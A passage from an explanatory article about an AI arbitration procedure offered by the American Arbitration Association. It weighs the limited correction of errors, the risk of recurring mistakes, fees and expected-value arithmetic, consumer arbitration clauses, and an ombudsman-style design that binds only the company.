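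In effect, the parties accept human review as a safeguard and give up most of the evidence that could show it failed. The AAA could solve this by having its platform record which documents the arbitrator opened, how long they spent on each, and what they changed. If a party challenged the award, the AAA could release the record to a judge without making the arbitrator testify. The record would also protect honest arbitrators from losing parties who assume that a machine did everything.

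The rules also leave almost no room to correct a mistake. A party has 10 business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not reconsider the merits. If the award overlooks a receipt, the loser has to go to court. Federal law lets a court cancel an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, showed bias or committed misconduct, which includes refusing to hear important evidence. If nobody opened a party's position statement, a judge might find that the arbitrator refused to hear evidence. But an award based on a misread receipt would normally stand, and Horton doubts that even a hallucinated citation would be enough by itself to cancel one.

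Ordinary arbitration has most of these limits too, but an AI arbitrator could repeat the same mistake in many awards without anyone being able to correct it on appeal. Suppose the model misreads a common clause about late payment. Each losing party sees only its own confidential award, so it cannot tell that the mistake is recurring, and no higher tribunal rules on the clause. The AAA is the only organisation that sees all the awards, so it would have to look for such patterns itself.

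The parties can avoid much of this by agreeing at the start, as the rules allow, that the award will be advisory. Either can then reject it and go to court or ordinary arbitration. The AAA has also had optional appeal rules for its ordinary arbitrations since 2013. An advisory award seems a good choice for a first attempt with an unproven tool, although a wealthy loser can reject it to wear the other side down.

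### Cheaper claims and real choices

The best argument for accepting these limits is that many people would otherwise get no decision at all. A right of appeal doesn't help someone who can't afford the first hearing, and McCormack told The Verge that 92 per cent of Americans cannot afford help with their legal problems.

The AAA charges the claimant $2,500, which covers its own fee and the arbitrator's. Suppose this reflects the advertised saving of 35 to 45 per cent, so that the same case would otherwise cost about $3,850 to $4,550. A subcontractor with an even chance of winning $6,000 can expect $3,000 on average. The claim is worth bringing at the lower price, with an expected gain of $500, but not at the higher one. (The sums leave out the cost of preparing the case and assume that the winner does not recover the fee, though the award can order the loser to pay it.)

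If a right of appeal cut the rate of wrong awards from 10 to 7 per cent, roughly as in the two-tier model, it would be worth an average of $180 per case on a $6,000 claim, far less than the $1,350 to $2,050 that the AI procedure saves. On a $100,000 claim it would be worth $3,000, so giving up the appeal would be a bad bargain unless appealing was expensive. This supports both the AAA's decision to start with small disputes and Gorer's worry about a system in which people with small claims get the AI and people with large ones get careful human attention.

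Even $2,500 is far too much for most consumer disputes. In Canadian dollars, it is well over 20 times the C$125 in fees that Moffatt paid in British Columbia, and it would make no sense for a debt like Ms Pritchard's. If the AAA moves into consumer cases, it will need either a much lower fee or a company that pays most of it. A company that pays will also want to choose the procedure, which it can do in its standard terms.

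At present, a respondent whose contract provides only for AAA arbitration can decline the AI procedure and get an ordinary one. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree to the AI arbitrator in advance. Two construction firms with lawyers can consider such a clause before signing, but someone buying a phone would almost certainly agree to it without reading it.

American law generally enforces arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, and the US Supreme Court upheld a clause that required individual arbitration and ruled out a class action. Hardly anyone would arbitrate over $30, even with a very cheap AI, so such a clause can end a dispute for thousands of customers at once. English law, by contrast, automatically treats an arbitration clause as unfair to a consumer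 if the claim is for £5,000 or less.

McCormack argues that consumers and employees do better in arbitration than people assume. She says they are far more likely to get a hearing and some award than in court, where many employment claims end before anyone hears the evidence. The AAA also requires companies to submit their consumer clauses for a fairness check. But comparing hearing rates leaves out people who never filed a claim because of the arbitration clause, and counting awards doesn't show whether they were correct.

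A fairer design would bind the company but leave the consumer free to reject the result. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already works this way. If a customer accepts an ombudsman's final decision, the bank or insurer must comply, but a customer who rejects it can still go to court. An AI arbitrator on those terms could make small claims much cheaper without asking anyone to give up an appeal in a contract they hadn't read. Companies would probably dislike paying for a procedure that only they had to obey, so a regulator would have to require it.
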